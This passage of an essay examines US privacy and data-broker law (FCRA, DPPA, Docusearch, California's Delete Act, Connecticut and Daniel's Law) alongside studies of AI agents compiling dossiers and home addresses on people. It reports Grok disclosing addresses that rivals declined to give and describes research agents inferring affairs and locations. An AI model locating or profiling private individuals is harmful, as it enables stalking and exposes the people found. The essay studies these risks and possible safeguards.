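For decades, US law has allowed access to some personal data only for certain purposes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) covers consumer reports, which lenders, employers, insurers and landlords use to judge applicants. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* lists the circumstances in which a company may supply one, "and no other". They include a credit application, a job, an insurance policy, a court order, and the written instructions of the person in the report, but not curiosity about a neighbour.

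The Act also requires buyers to identify themselves and certify their purpose and that they will use the report for nothing else, according to the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*. The seller must make a reasonable effort to verify a new buyer's identity and stated use before supplying a report. The person in the report can later ask who obtained it during the past year, or the past two years if the purpose was employment. A similar right would be useful for people looked up by an agent, because otherwise only the company running the agent can read its log.

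The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, which Congress passed after the murder of Rebecca Schaeffer, sets conditions on access to motor-vehicle records. A state may release a driver's personal details only for listed uses, such as serving court papers or investigating an insurance claim, or with the driver's written consent. Most recipients who resell the data must keep records for five years of who received it and for what purpose. The act also prohibits lying to obtain a record.

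If a request fits none of the listed uses, the DPPA also lets states send the driver a copy and release the record only if the driver agrees. An agent could handle the reunion organiser's request the same way, though the letter could go to the wrong household if the listing is old.

Under the DPPA's list of permitted purposes, the process server could get Tolliver's address, the neighbour could get it only with Tolliver's consent, and her ex-partner would have to lie to get it. Contextual integrity gives similar answers, but a clerk can apply the list without any theory of privacy. However, the list also allows access by licensed investigators acting for a permitted purpose. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* calls this ironic, since Schaeffer's killer had hired an investigator.

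### How people-search sites avoid the FCRA

Neither law covers the typical people-search listing. The DPPA applies only to data from motor-vehicle departments. The FCRA applies to companies that assemble information about things like a person's credit or character, but only when buyers use it for decisions about credit, jobs, housing and the like, or the company expects them to. So people-search sites tell customers not to use their reports for those decisions.

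A disclaimer isn't enough if the site's marketing contradicts it. The FTC explained this after a case against a company that sold 99-cent apps for checking criminal records. The company said the apps were not for use in employment while advertising them to people who were hiring.

The FTC has brought similar cases against well-known people-search companies. In 2012 Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters, with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume", without verifying who its users were or whether they had a permissible purpose. In 2023 TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate agreed to pay $5.8 million. They sold subscriptions with unlimited searches, and according to the FTC they bought search ads on phrases such as "best background check for landlords" despite their disclaimers. Instant Checkmate had already settled similar charges in 2014.

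These cases punished companies for selling to employers and landlords without the required checks, but they didn't establish that a site must ask every customer for a purpose. The 2023 order required the two companies to monitor whether they were operating as consumer reporting agencies, and to follow the FCRA when they were. A site can therefore comply by turning away landlords and employers, whose purposes the FCRA permits, while still selling addresses to people who give no reason, which is nearly the opposite of what a safeguard against stalking should do.

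In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal regulator, proposed closing part of the gap. Under its proposal, the FCRA would have covered any later sale of names, addresses or ages that a company had collected for credit reports. The lawyers Bell, Safchuk and Leonhardt objected that the statute doesn't cover data that merely identifies someone, because such data has no bearing on their credit or character. The Bureau dropped the proposal in May 2025. Its withdrawal notice, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), cites changed policy and commenters' doubts about the Bureau's legal authority. Even if the rule had survived, it probably wouldn't have covered addresses taken directly from deeds or voter rolls.

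### Remsburg v. Docusearch

State courts can impose a duty of care where these statutes don't apply. In the summer of 1999, a New Hampshire man, Liam Youens, paid Docusearch, an online investigation service, about $200 over six weeks for Amy Boyer's Social Security number, home address and workplace. A subcontractor got the workplace by phoning Boyer under a false identity. On 15 October Youens shot Boyer dead as she left work, then killed himself.

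Helen Remsburg sued on behalf of Boyer's estate, and the federal court hearing the case asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court whether Docusearch owed Boyer a duty. Private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from crimes by third parties, but the state judges made an exception in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (2003). They reasoned that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results of selling personal information, so an investigator or information broker must take reasonable care before disclosing it. They considered this "especially true" when the seller doesn't know the client or the client's purpose.

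The same opinion held that Boyer's workplace was not private, because anyone could see her come and go. The duty of care therefore doesn't seem to depend on the information being secret, which weakens the brokers' defence that they only repeat public information. Privacy International's *New Hampshire Supreme Court rules information brokers liable for harms* credits the ruling with making the investigation industry regulate itself more carefully.

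But the court didn't say what reasonable care consists of, or whether Docusearch had failed to take it. The ruling binds only New Hampshire's courts, and it concerns businesses that sell information about people. A company that sells a general-purpose agent could argue that its position is different, although an agent finding an address for a stranger without asking why looks a lot like what worried the judges.

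Several of the designs might also have failed in this case. Youens gave his name, a New Hampshire address and a phone number, and he paid by credit card, so he would probably have passed a basic identity check. One of Docusearch's two owners was a licensed investigator, so a rule admitting only licensed professionals might not have stopped the search either. Asking Youens his purpose might have stopped it, but only if he had answered honestly or somebody had checked his answer.

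### When people lie about their purpose

The usual objection to asking for a purpose is that dangerous people will invent one. Data brokers have had this problem even with business customers. ChoicePoint, which sold data to more than 50,000 businesses, advertised a "rigorous credentialing process". The FTC alleged that it still approved buyers who lied about their credentials and whose applications raised obvious warning signs. More than 163,000 people's records were compromised. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $15 million, visit some customers' premises, and audit how customers used its reports.

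Police searches of licence-plate cameras are a more recent test, in which employers have vetted the users. Officers can search Flock Safety's network of more than 120,000 roadside cameras for a car's movements, and their departments agree by contract to do so only for genuine investigations. According to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), authorities have charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, most of them Flock's. In 26 cases, police or prosecutors said the officers had spied on people such as wives, girlfriends and exes.

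Requiring officers to type a reason for each search did little to prevent misuse, and it is barely a check if nobody reads the reasons. Prosecutors say a Milwaukee officer entered "investigation" for each of 179 searches for a woman he was dating and her former partner, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), maintained by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm.

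Supporters of logs can reply that the logs exposed many of these officers. In Mooresville, North Carolina, where officers must enter a reason for each search, an audit found 31 searches that an officer allegedly made to track her boyfriend's ex-wife (ABC7's *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*). Flock now requires departments to use software that looks for abnormal searches, and KQ2 reports that the software flagged an officer in Shively. The known cases are also few compared with Flock's 140,000 active users, though nobody knows how many others went undetected or how many officers avoided misusing the system because they knew their searches were logged.

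This reply is weaker for home addresses. Tracking a car takes repeated searches, and a good audit should reveal that a police chief has looked up his ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. Finding an address may take one search that looks like any other, and an audit the following month would come too late to protect the person who lives there. Logs can expose bulk lookups and habitual snooping, but they do much less to prevent a single attack, especially by someone who, like Youens, doesn't expect to face the consequences.

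Evidence is a better safeguard than a stated reason. Privacy advocates have suggested that Flock require a criminal case number for every search. An agent could likewise ask a process server for a docket number and check that the court's records name Tolliver as a party. Someone lying about their purpose would then need a real case involving Tolliver. Some abusive ex-partners have one, such as a custody case, so the agent should also look for a restraining order where court records allow it. Few purposes are this easy to verify, and an agent could not use court records to confirm that someone is organising a reunion.

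### Identity checks and missing documents

Checking identity means collecting data, often from people who are trying to reduce the data companies hold about them. In August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026), California's privacy regulator, announced that the data broker LocateSmarter must pay $116,490. The company had registered late and allegedly demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before they could opt out of the sale of their data. The regulator warned that such a demand could intimidate people into giving up.

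An agent's developer could make the same mistake on a larger scale if it kept copies of driving licences next to a log of searches. It could avoid most of the danger by having a separate service check the document, report only whether it matches, and delete the copy. Users would still have to trust that service. The developer wouldn't need documents at all to give a confirmation or a city-level answer, or to set a low cap on ordinary accounts.

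Some people can't prove their identity with documents. A woman who fled a violent home may have left her papers behind, and someone who recently changed their name may have papers that don't match the listing. A strict identity rule would turn them away while admitting a stalker with a valid passport and a plausible story. The company could let a shelter's advocate vouch for them, though it would then have to verify the advocate. It could also require documents only for requests that reveal a current street address. A survivor could then learn which sites list her without proving who she is, as long as the agent named only the sites.

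## The case for removing the data through deletion laws

All of these checks leave the listing online. Supporters of deletion laws would rather have it taken down, so that neither an agent nor a person can read the address on that site. They would make data brokers responsible for this, who collect the information and make money from it.

Deletion appeals to people worried about agents mainly because it works whatever the AI company does. A blocklist restricts only the agents whose makers install it, and Grok gave out addresses when its rivals declined to. Once a listing is deleted, Grok can't find it, and neither can a model that someone runs on their own computer or a person searching by hand. When Connecticut passed a deletion law in 2026, Consumer Reports welcomed it partly because it should make people harder to stalk.

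Deletion also leaves the decision to the person listed. An agent can't know whether Marian Tolliver wants her old neighbour to have her new address, but she can delete the listing if she doesn't. But deletion removes the listing for everyone, including the executor and the process server. They could still search county records, and many professionals would keep access to their commercial databases, because California's law exempts data that the FCRA and certain other federal laws already cover.

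### How California's Delete Act works

California's 2023 Delete Act lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker at once. They could already ask a company to delete their data, but that right was of little use against brokers they had never heard of.

Deletion starts with a public register of data brokers. A business that acted as a data broker in one year must register with CalPrivacy by 31 January of the next and pay a $6,000 fee. It must also disclose what kinds of data it collected and whether it shared any with certain recipients, such as law enforcement, foreign adversaries or developers of generative AI. A broker that files incorrect information risks a fine of $200 for each day the error stays in the register, and CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that unintentional errors are treated the same as deliberate ones.

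Residents file deletion requests through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which opened in January 2026. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that another state agency first checks that the person lives in California and passes on only the result. The resident then enters a name, email address and phone number, and can add other identifiers, such as a phone's advertising ID.

DROP hashes these details, which means it turns them into scrambled codes. The same input always produces the same code, so a broker can hash its own records the same way and look for matches. It learns whose record to delete only when two codes match. This protects people who file, since the state never gives brokers a readable list of them. But a misspelt name or an old email address produces a different code, so a record can survive unless some other detail matches.

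Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to collect new deletion requests at least every 45 days. The results can take up to 90 days to reach the person who filed. Brokers must also keep a suppression list of people who have asked for deletion, so that they recognise them in data they buy later. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*, a broker that acquires someone's details again must delete them in the next cycle and may not sell or share new information about that person in the meantime. These rules deal with relisting, which forces people who file by hand to start over every few months.

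A broker that refuses a deletion request must report the refusal and name the exemption it relies on. A broker that ignores requests faces a fine of $200 per request per day. Independent auditors will check compliance every three years, starting in January 2028.

### The first results

By the start of October 2026, more than 550,000 Californians had signed up, up from about 300,000 in June, when CalPrivacy's *Privacy momentum builds* (2026) appeared. A broker that ignored 550,000 valid requests would in theory face a fine of $110 million a day. CalPrivacy reports that 99% of consumers had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 of the more than 650 registered brokers.

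These are impressive numbers for a system that had been processing requests for about two months, but they are weak evidence of whether home addresses have come down. They come from the brokers' own reports, which nobody has to audit before 2028. They are also counts of brokers, and most brokers on the register aren't people-search sites. A hundred marketing companies could delete their files on a woman while the one site that shows her street address for free keeps its listing. Searching for a sample of DROP users on the main people-search sites before and after they file would test this, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

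So far, enforcement has mostly concerned registration. In September 2026 a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That is the standard daily fine for 182 days. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists six companies that faced orders under the Delete Act between January and late August 2026. None of those cases could show what happens to a broker that ignores DROP, because brokers had until mid-September to process their first batch of deletion requests.

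### Who and what the system misses

A single request reaches only brokers that have registered. He and colleagues counted about three times as many brokers as California's register contains. Some of the brokers they counted may have closed or may hold nothing on Californians, so the gap is probably smaller. But between June and October, months after the January deadline, the register grew from 581 brokers to more than 650, which suggests that many companies were late or hadn't realised the law applied to them.

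Deletion laws are harder to enforce against brokers abroad. The six companies in the 2026 orders include WINR Data, an Australian firm, so being abroad doesn't by itself protect a company that wants to keep doing business in California. But a site with anonymous owners and no American assets has much less reason to cooperate. Even one such site could undo the benefit for a person, since a search engine may bring up the only listing left.

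Delay matters most to people in immediate danger. A woman who files a deletion request on the day she moves out may wait six weeks before a broker even collects it. Search engines can also keep an old copy of a listing after the site removes it, so an agent might still read her address in a search excerpt for a while. She can ask the search engine to refresh or remove the result, but this gives her another task at a difficult time.

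Her relatives' listings may also reveal where she lives. If she deletes her own record but the brother she lives with doesn't delete his, a former partner may still use his to find their house.

Few people file deletion requests. California has about 39 million residents, so 550,000 requests amount to 1.4% of them. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that, before DROP began processing requests, close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported no deletion requests from Californians. Some companies had made requests hard to file. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) mentions 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept those pages out of Google's search results, which reporters revealed in 2025.

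The low share of Californians who have filed matters less if the people in most danger are the most likely to file. That seems plausible, since shelters and police unions can tell the people they serve about DROP, but there are no figures on it. For bulk lookups, the low share is a serious weakness. If someone looked up 1,000 ordinary Californians who had filed at the average rate, DROP would protect only about 14 of them, even if every request worked.

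Only California residents can use the system. Tolliver lives in Ohio, so she must still file a deletion request with each site herself, hire a removal service, or have an agent file the requests for her.

### How much removal services remove

Two studies have measured how well removal works on that route. In the first, in 2024, Consumer Reports signed volunteers up with seven removal services and checked 13 people-search sites for their details over four months. For a comparison group, it had opt-out requests sent by hand. The services together removed only 35% of the listings, while the requests sent by hand removed 70%. Among the services, Optery did best with 68%, followed by EasyOptOuts with 65%, and the two weakest removed about 6% each.

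Only a few volunteers tried each service, so the gap between Optery and EasyOptOuts could be chance, but the gap between 68% and 6% is too wide for that. Careful manual requests to the right sites removed most listings even without a law like the Delete Act, though nearly a third stayed online.

He and colleagues found that four services removed 48.2% of the records they identified, though many of those records belonged to strangers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Consumer Reports searched a fixed set of sites, while He and colleagues relied on the records the services found.

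DROP could do better than either because it is enforced with fines and covers far more brokers. But legal exemptions also limit it, and one of them covers much of what people-search sites sell.

### Public records and Connecticut's answer

The Delete Act doesn't require brokers to delete publicly available information, and CalPrivacy gives information from a public record as an example. A site can therefore keep an address it copied from a property deed, but must delete a mobile number it bought from a shop's loyalty scheme. The address is the part of the profile that can get someone killed. Some sites may remove the whole profile because that is simpler than tracing the source of each line, but the law doesn't require them to.

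Connecticut's attorney general ran into the same difficulty. Nearly a third (22) of the consumer complaints his office received about the state's privacy law in 2025 involved companies or data that might be exempt, and many of those were about people-search sites. The *Office of the Attorney General's 2025 Enforcement Report* (2026) calls the sites' profiles "a far cry from public information" and urges the legislature to narrow the exemption.

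According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, a law that Connecticut's legislature passed in May 2026 lets people have publicly available information deleted when someone has combined it into a profile that users of a public website can see, free or for a fee. That describes a people-search listing almost exactly. A property deed stays public, but the site can no longer use it as a reason to keep the profile. The law follows Sherman's distinction between paper records and searchable databases.

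The same statute made Connecticut the second state to plan a central deletion system. Davis+Gilbert's *Connecticut's Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* (2026) compares it with California's:

| | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|
| Single request available | Since January 2026 | By July 2028 |
| How the state verifies the person | Residency check by a separate agency | Driving licence number |
| How often brokers collect requests | Every 45 days | Every 45 days |
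| Annual fee for brokers | $6,000 | $2,500 |
| Fine | $200 per request per day | Up to $200 per violation per day |
| First independent audits | January 2028 | July 2031 |

Until 2028, people in Connecticut have a broader deletion right than Californians but must use it one site at a time. California has the better system for requests, and no state yet combines it with the broader right. Connecticut's reliance on licence numbers may also shut out people who don't drive, unless the regulations provide another way to file.

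### Other states, Congress and the EU

Most broker laws require much less. Vermont created the first state register in 2018, and Texas and Oregon followed in 2023. Brokers there have to register, pay a fee and disclose some of their practices, but none of the three laws set up a central system for deletion requests. As first enacted, they all capped the fine for failing to register at $10,000 a year, which a large broker could treat as a cost of doing business. The registers still help people, and the removal services they hire, find out which companies exist. New Jersey's broker law took effect in June 2026, though Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that the state has delayed registration until spring.

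Senators Bill Cassidy and Jon Ossoff proposed a national version of DROP, to be run by the FTC, in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither bill passed. Congress did pass the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022, named after Esther Salas's son, which bars data brokers from selling the home addresses of federal judges and their families.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the opposite presumption, that a company needs a legal basis before it collects anyone's data, even from public sources. The company must also usually tell people that it has their data. People can demand erasure on several grounds, for instance that the company no longer needs the data or had no right to it, and the company normally has a month to respond. An American-style people-search site would struggle to justify its whole business under these rules, so fewer Europeans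 should need to file requests.

Even the GDPR is hard to enforce against companies abroad. Clearview AI, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from photos on the web, disputes the authority of the European regulators that have fined it tens of millions of euros. The GDPR's right to erasure also has an exception for freedom of expression, so a European newspaper can refuse to delete a story. American courts have to settle a similar conflict between deletion and free expression without such a clause.

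### Could an AI company be a data broker?

A deletion law might also bind an AI company directly, if the company's product counts as selling data. CalPrivacy's *Personal information and data brokers* explains that California's test is whether a business sells details it got from somewhere other than the people concerned. The state's broad definition of selling can include making personal information available for money. An AI company is therefore arguably selling Tolliver's mobile number if its chatbot gives the number to a paying subscriber who asks for it.

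The company could reply that it sells a general tool rather than data and searches only when a user asks. It might also be able to say that it keeps no file on Tolliver. These arguments are stronger for an agent that reads a live page in the user's own browser than for a search tool that draws on an index the company built and stores. The public-record exemption would also help the company, because in California an address from a deed generally isn't "personal information". Search engines have shown people's addresses for decades, and regulators don't seem to have treated them as brokers.

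A dispute over whether an AI company is a data broker may be more likely in Connecticut than in California. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) defines a data broker as a company that sells or licenses "brokered personal data" to anyone else, without California's requirement that the business have no direct relationship with the person concerned. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is a sale under that definition, and no regulator appears to have brought a case. For now, AI companies are listed in the registers as customers. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reports that brokers have disclosed sales to generative AI firms.

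If an AI company did have to register, it would need to check its answers against the state's deletion lists. The lists would act as a blocklist of people instead of sites, protecting anyone who had filed a deletion request, no matter where the agent found their details. This would be awkward to run, because an agent that has found only a name and a street might lack the email address or phone number it needs for a match.

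### The free-speech objection

People-search companies say deletion laws punish them for publishing the truth. Spokeo and several others have sued Connecticut's attorney general over the state's new right to delete profiles. According to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*, they argue that the law singles out companies that publish publicly available material and threatens them with "draconian penalties".

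Their best precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case. Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont banned selling or using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but researchers and others could still use them. The Court struck down the law 6–3. The majority treated creating and sharing information as speech, and it objected that Vermont had singled out one kind of message, marketing, and one kind of speaker, drug companies.

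Connecticut's law looks vulnerable on the second point. A local newspaper can print who bought which house, using the same deeds as a people-search site, but the deletion right targets websites that compile profiles. The state can answer that compiling does the harm because it lets a stranger find one woman by typing in her name, which a list of last month's house sales doesn't allow.

Whether such a law survives depends largely on how closely judges examine it. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often apply to commercial speech, the state must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. Advocates of privacy laws want intermediate scrutiny. EPIC told the Third Circuit that *Sorrell* concerned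 only laws that discriminate by viewpoint, and that courts apply at most intermediate scrutiny when a law regulates the commercial disclosure of personal information.

EPIC reads *Sorrell* narrowly, but part of the opinion supports its wider point. The majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, rather than to almost everyone except marketers. A general privacy law may therefore be safer than one aimed at a single industry.

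### Daniel's Law in court

EPIC made that argument in the fight over Daniel's Law, which New Jersey passed in 2020 after the murder of Daniel Anderl. The law lets judges, prosecutors, police officers and their immediate families tell a business to stop disclosing their home address or unpublished phone number. The business must comply within ten business days, far less time than DROP allows. If it doesn't, each violation can cost it at least $1,000, so a site that left up the addresses of 10,000 officers could owe $10 million. Atlas has sued more than a hundred companies under the law.

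The companies say that the law is unconstitutional on its face, so no court should enforce it against anyone. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Atlas Data Privacy v We Inform* (2025) replies that laws protecting the privacy of the home have long coexisted with the First Amendment and that most of the speech at issue is commercial. Atlas Data Privacy (2025) relies on older cases about the press, which allow a state to punish the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only to further an interest of the highest order. Protecting judges' lives would presumably qualify, though the companies can question whether that requires a fine for every stale listing.

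Before ruling, the Third Circuit asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what state of mind a company must have to be liable under Daniel's Law. The ACLU of New Jersey had urged the state judges to require more than negligence, so that the law would be easier to defend. They unanimously declined on 12 August 2026. New Jersey Globe's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault* explains that a business that keeps disclosing an address after receiving a valid request is liable even if it wasn't negligent.

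That reading gives people more protection but makes the law harder to defend. A company can now lose a case because a spam filter caught the notice, or because a supplier's new file restored an old address without anyone noticing. Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* reported that First Amendment experts thought the ruling had probably doomed the statute. The Third Circuit has not yet decided the question, and has since refused to pause the lawsuits in the meantime.

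In the most recent appeal ruling, on 27 October 2026, the Fourth Circuit struck down West Virginia's version of the law, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*. The judges found that it restricted speech because of its content and made brokers liable in too many circumstances. They also noted that, unlike other states' laws, it let officials sue without first asking the company to take the address down.

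New Jersey's law has a better chance because it requires that first request, as do DROP and Connecticut's deletion right. A law built on requests doesn't punish a company that had no idea anyone objected. But it still applies to some content and not to other content, and lower courts already disagree about how strictly to review that distinction. The trial judge in West Virginia rejected the gentler approach of a federal judge in New Jersey and applied strict scrutiny, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal court in New Jersey upheld Daniel's Law again, this time against a political fundraising company, even though the court accepted that the law regulated political speech in that case.

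California's Delete Act seems legally safer than either law, largely because it exempts public records, which brokers have the best claim to publish. That exemption also makes it less effective at removing home addresses. Connecticut's law would do far more to keep an address away from an agent, but people-search companies are asking a court to strike it down.

Deletion laws can also go too far by hiding records from people with a good reason to see them. In 2025 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld Daniel's Law against Charlie Kratovil, a journalist who had learned that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours away, in Cape May, and wanted to publish the address. The judges thought he could make his point by naming the town. That is a fair compromise for one story, and it resembles an agent giving the city but withholding the street. But New Jersey also removes protected people's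 details from official records, and Devine (2026) complains in *The Price of Fear* that this has damaged access to real-estate records and shields a growing class of public employees from scrutiny. If a law covers only brokers, an agent may still be able to find the address in a property deed, but extending the law to deeds removes the record a tenant would use to check a landlord.

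## How much an agent can find without people-search sites

An agent barred from people-search sites could still look for an address in county deeds, campaign websites, old news stories, club newsletters and social media. If agents can find the same facts there, blocking people-search sites inconveniences honest users while protecting almost nobody.

Recent experiments show that agents can learn a great deal about people from scattered sources. But the experiments mostly concern life histories, while supporters of a block worry mainly about home addresses.

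### Addresses and life histories

A people-search site gives an agent an ordinary American's street address almost at once, with very little work beyond choosing the right person. Radaris, one large network of these sites, covers so many people that Krebs on Security considers the chances "excellent" that a Google search for any American's name will prominently show a Radaris listing.

Without people-search sites, how much an agent can find depends on who the person is. Marian Tolliver, the fictional classmate, has a professional profile and once appeared in a local news item, and these might reveal her employer and her town. The county has a deed with her name on it if she owns her house, but not if she rents, and in that case she may never have put her address online. A candidate for office or someone who runs a business from home is much easier to find.

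Tolliver's life history includes where she studied, whom she has dated, what she believes and where she spends her weekends. A people-search listing may name her relatives and employers, but an agent has to find most of the rest in posts, photos, award lists and other people's web pages, and then combine it.

US courts have recognised that collecting such details can be invasive even if anyone could observe each one. Paleka and colleagues note that, under the mosaic theory, courts treat the long-term collection of facts such as a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment. But the amendment restricts only the government, so it doesn't stop an ex-partner from using an agent to collect these details.

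### Dossiers on 140 volunteers

In December 2026, Paleka and colleagues published a test of what an agent can find out about a person. Their agent writes a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. It starts from a name and enough detail to rule out other people with the same name, then searches, forms guesses about the person and checks them against other sources. The researchers haven't released the agent, in order to limit misuse, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study.

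About 140 people agreed to let the agent investigate them, and 89 of them assessed the results. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100. Participants rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,200 at a private investigator's rates.

About 80% of participants found at least one fact that they had thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median participant found 11 surprises. In one dossier, the agent had worked out the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped, exposing an affair that the participant had considered well hidden. Another dossier described the disappearance of a participant's father, which most of the participant's friends didn't know about. People-search listings don't usually contain anything like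 this, so blocking those sites would probably not have prevented either discovery. Twenty-seven percent of participants thought that the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the researchers also compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. Both had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, on subjects such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. In about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation, they answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent matched that score for $16, and it reached 78% when the researchers let it spend an average of $70. It answered 15 questions that none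 of the investigators could.

With only seven volunteers, each accounted for about 14% of the score if the questions were spread evenly, so one person with an unusually open life could have changed the result noticeably. The investigators also had to work entirely online, while in an ordinary case they could have interviewed witnesses or visited a neighbourhood.

The fall in price matters most for bulk investigations, since a determined attacker with one target could probably find $284.

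Nearly 97% of participants found at least one error in their dossier, but the dossiers are so long that this can happen even when few statements are false. When the researchers closely checked the dossiers of 20 volunteers, they found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% were impossible to settle. At that rate, a dossier with 300 statements would contain about nine false ones. Some errors were harmless, such as when the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. But the agent also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, participants thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could do serious harm, which would be about one of the nine in a 300-statement dossier.

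One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false details online, including a different birth year and a fictional girlfriend. The agent concluded that the volunteer had done this deliberately. Only the girlfriend had any effect, and checking whether she existed added 5% to the cost. This was a single case, but it suggests that people can't easily protect themselves with a few false details.

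### Did the agent use people-search sites?

We can't tell what these results mean for a block without knowing where the volunteers lived and which lookup services the agent paid for. "Sources that anyone can query" could include people-search sites. Antipov mentions commercial databases and services that search old data leaks, and 爱范儿 mentions lookup services that anyone can buy, but neither names a service or gives the volunteers' countries. Some volunteers may have been European, since one example in the paper involves a home on a street with a German name and several of the researchers work in Zurich, but this is little more than a guess.

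If most of the people in the study were European, American people-search sites would have had little information about them, and blocking those sites would have changed the results very little. The study would then be strong evidence that agents can compile life histories without these sites, but poor evidence about American addresses, which are much easier to buy.

If most of the volunteers were American and the agent bought people-search reports about them, the study tested an agent with access to people-search sites, so opponents of a block could not cite it to show that agents don't need those sites. The agent may instead have used a service that searches leaked customer records. Such a service isn't a people-search site, but its records may include addresses, and a block that covered only people-search sites would not stop an agent from finding them.

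There is less evidence on home addresses than the headlines suggest. Paleka and colleagues write that the agent "occasionally" recovered home addresses, hidden relatives and evidence of affairs by going beyond web search. In one case it worked out an address from a clue in the family's email domain, and the volunteer thought the address wasn't recorded anywhere on the internet. Few people have an email domain that gives away their address, but the agent may have found other addresses in more ordinary ways. The press accounts don't report how many volunteers' current street addresses it found, which is the number most relevant to a block. The scores of 55% and 78% combine questions about homes with questions about families and relationships.

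By comparison, the free version of Grok gave correct home addresses for ten of the 33 people in Futurism's test, in reply to very short requests. The two tests used different people and methods, so they don't show how much the sites help. But they suggest that someone who only wants an address rarely needs a $100 investigation.

The researchers also asked participants how AI assistants should respond to requests to profile someone. According to 爱范儿, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse, 14% thought they should usually help, and 44% took neither position. The participants had volunteered to let an agent investigate them, so they may worry less about privacy than most people. But reading thousands of words about their own lives may have made them more worried.

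The survey question was about profiling, which is much broader than looking up an address. A participant could want an assistant to refuse to compile a dossier but still find an heir. The survey is therefore better evidence for refusing some tasks than for blocking some sites. The researchers want AI companies, before releasing a model, to test how well it can investigate ordinary people, much as they already test its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

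### Three levels of exposure

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, give a clearer account of where an agent gets its information. They divide what it can find into three levels, according to how much reasoning each requires:

- **Direct identifiable information** appears outright in a source, and a keyword search can find it. Examples are an email address and a phone number.
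- **Contextually inferred information** is something a reader can work out from a single source. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre, probably lives in Melbourne.
- **Aggregated mosaic information** is a conclusion that no single source contains. From one participant's posts about cafes and restaurants in two cities, the agent inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income. The participant confirmed all of it and was shocked.

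A people-search site can move an address from the third level to the first. Without the site, an agent may have to infer where someone lives from many small clues, and may fail.

Sixty other people rated how invasive each level would be in situations such as dating, work and contact with neighbours. Their ratings rose with each level, so they were more troubled by an agent combining facts than by the facts themselves. But they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who systematically investigates public information invades privacy at all.

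Chen and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer and gave it each person's name and main affiliation, such as a university. It searched for up to five rounds, using each round's findings to plan the next. The first test covered 30 researchers who had written papers for a computer science conference and agreed to take part. Chen's team chose researchers because so much reliable information about them is public, which makes this close to a worst case for privacy.

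The agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Each search took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3. Three PhD students doing the same task by hand found an average of 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The students weren't professional investigators, and they might have found much more in an afternoon. But few people would spend an afternoon on each of 30 strangers, and the agent could research all 30 for under $90.

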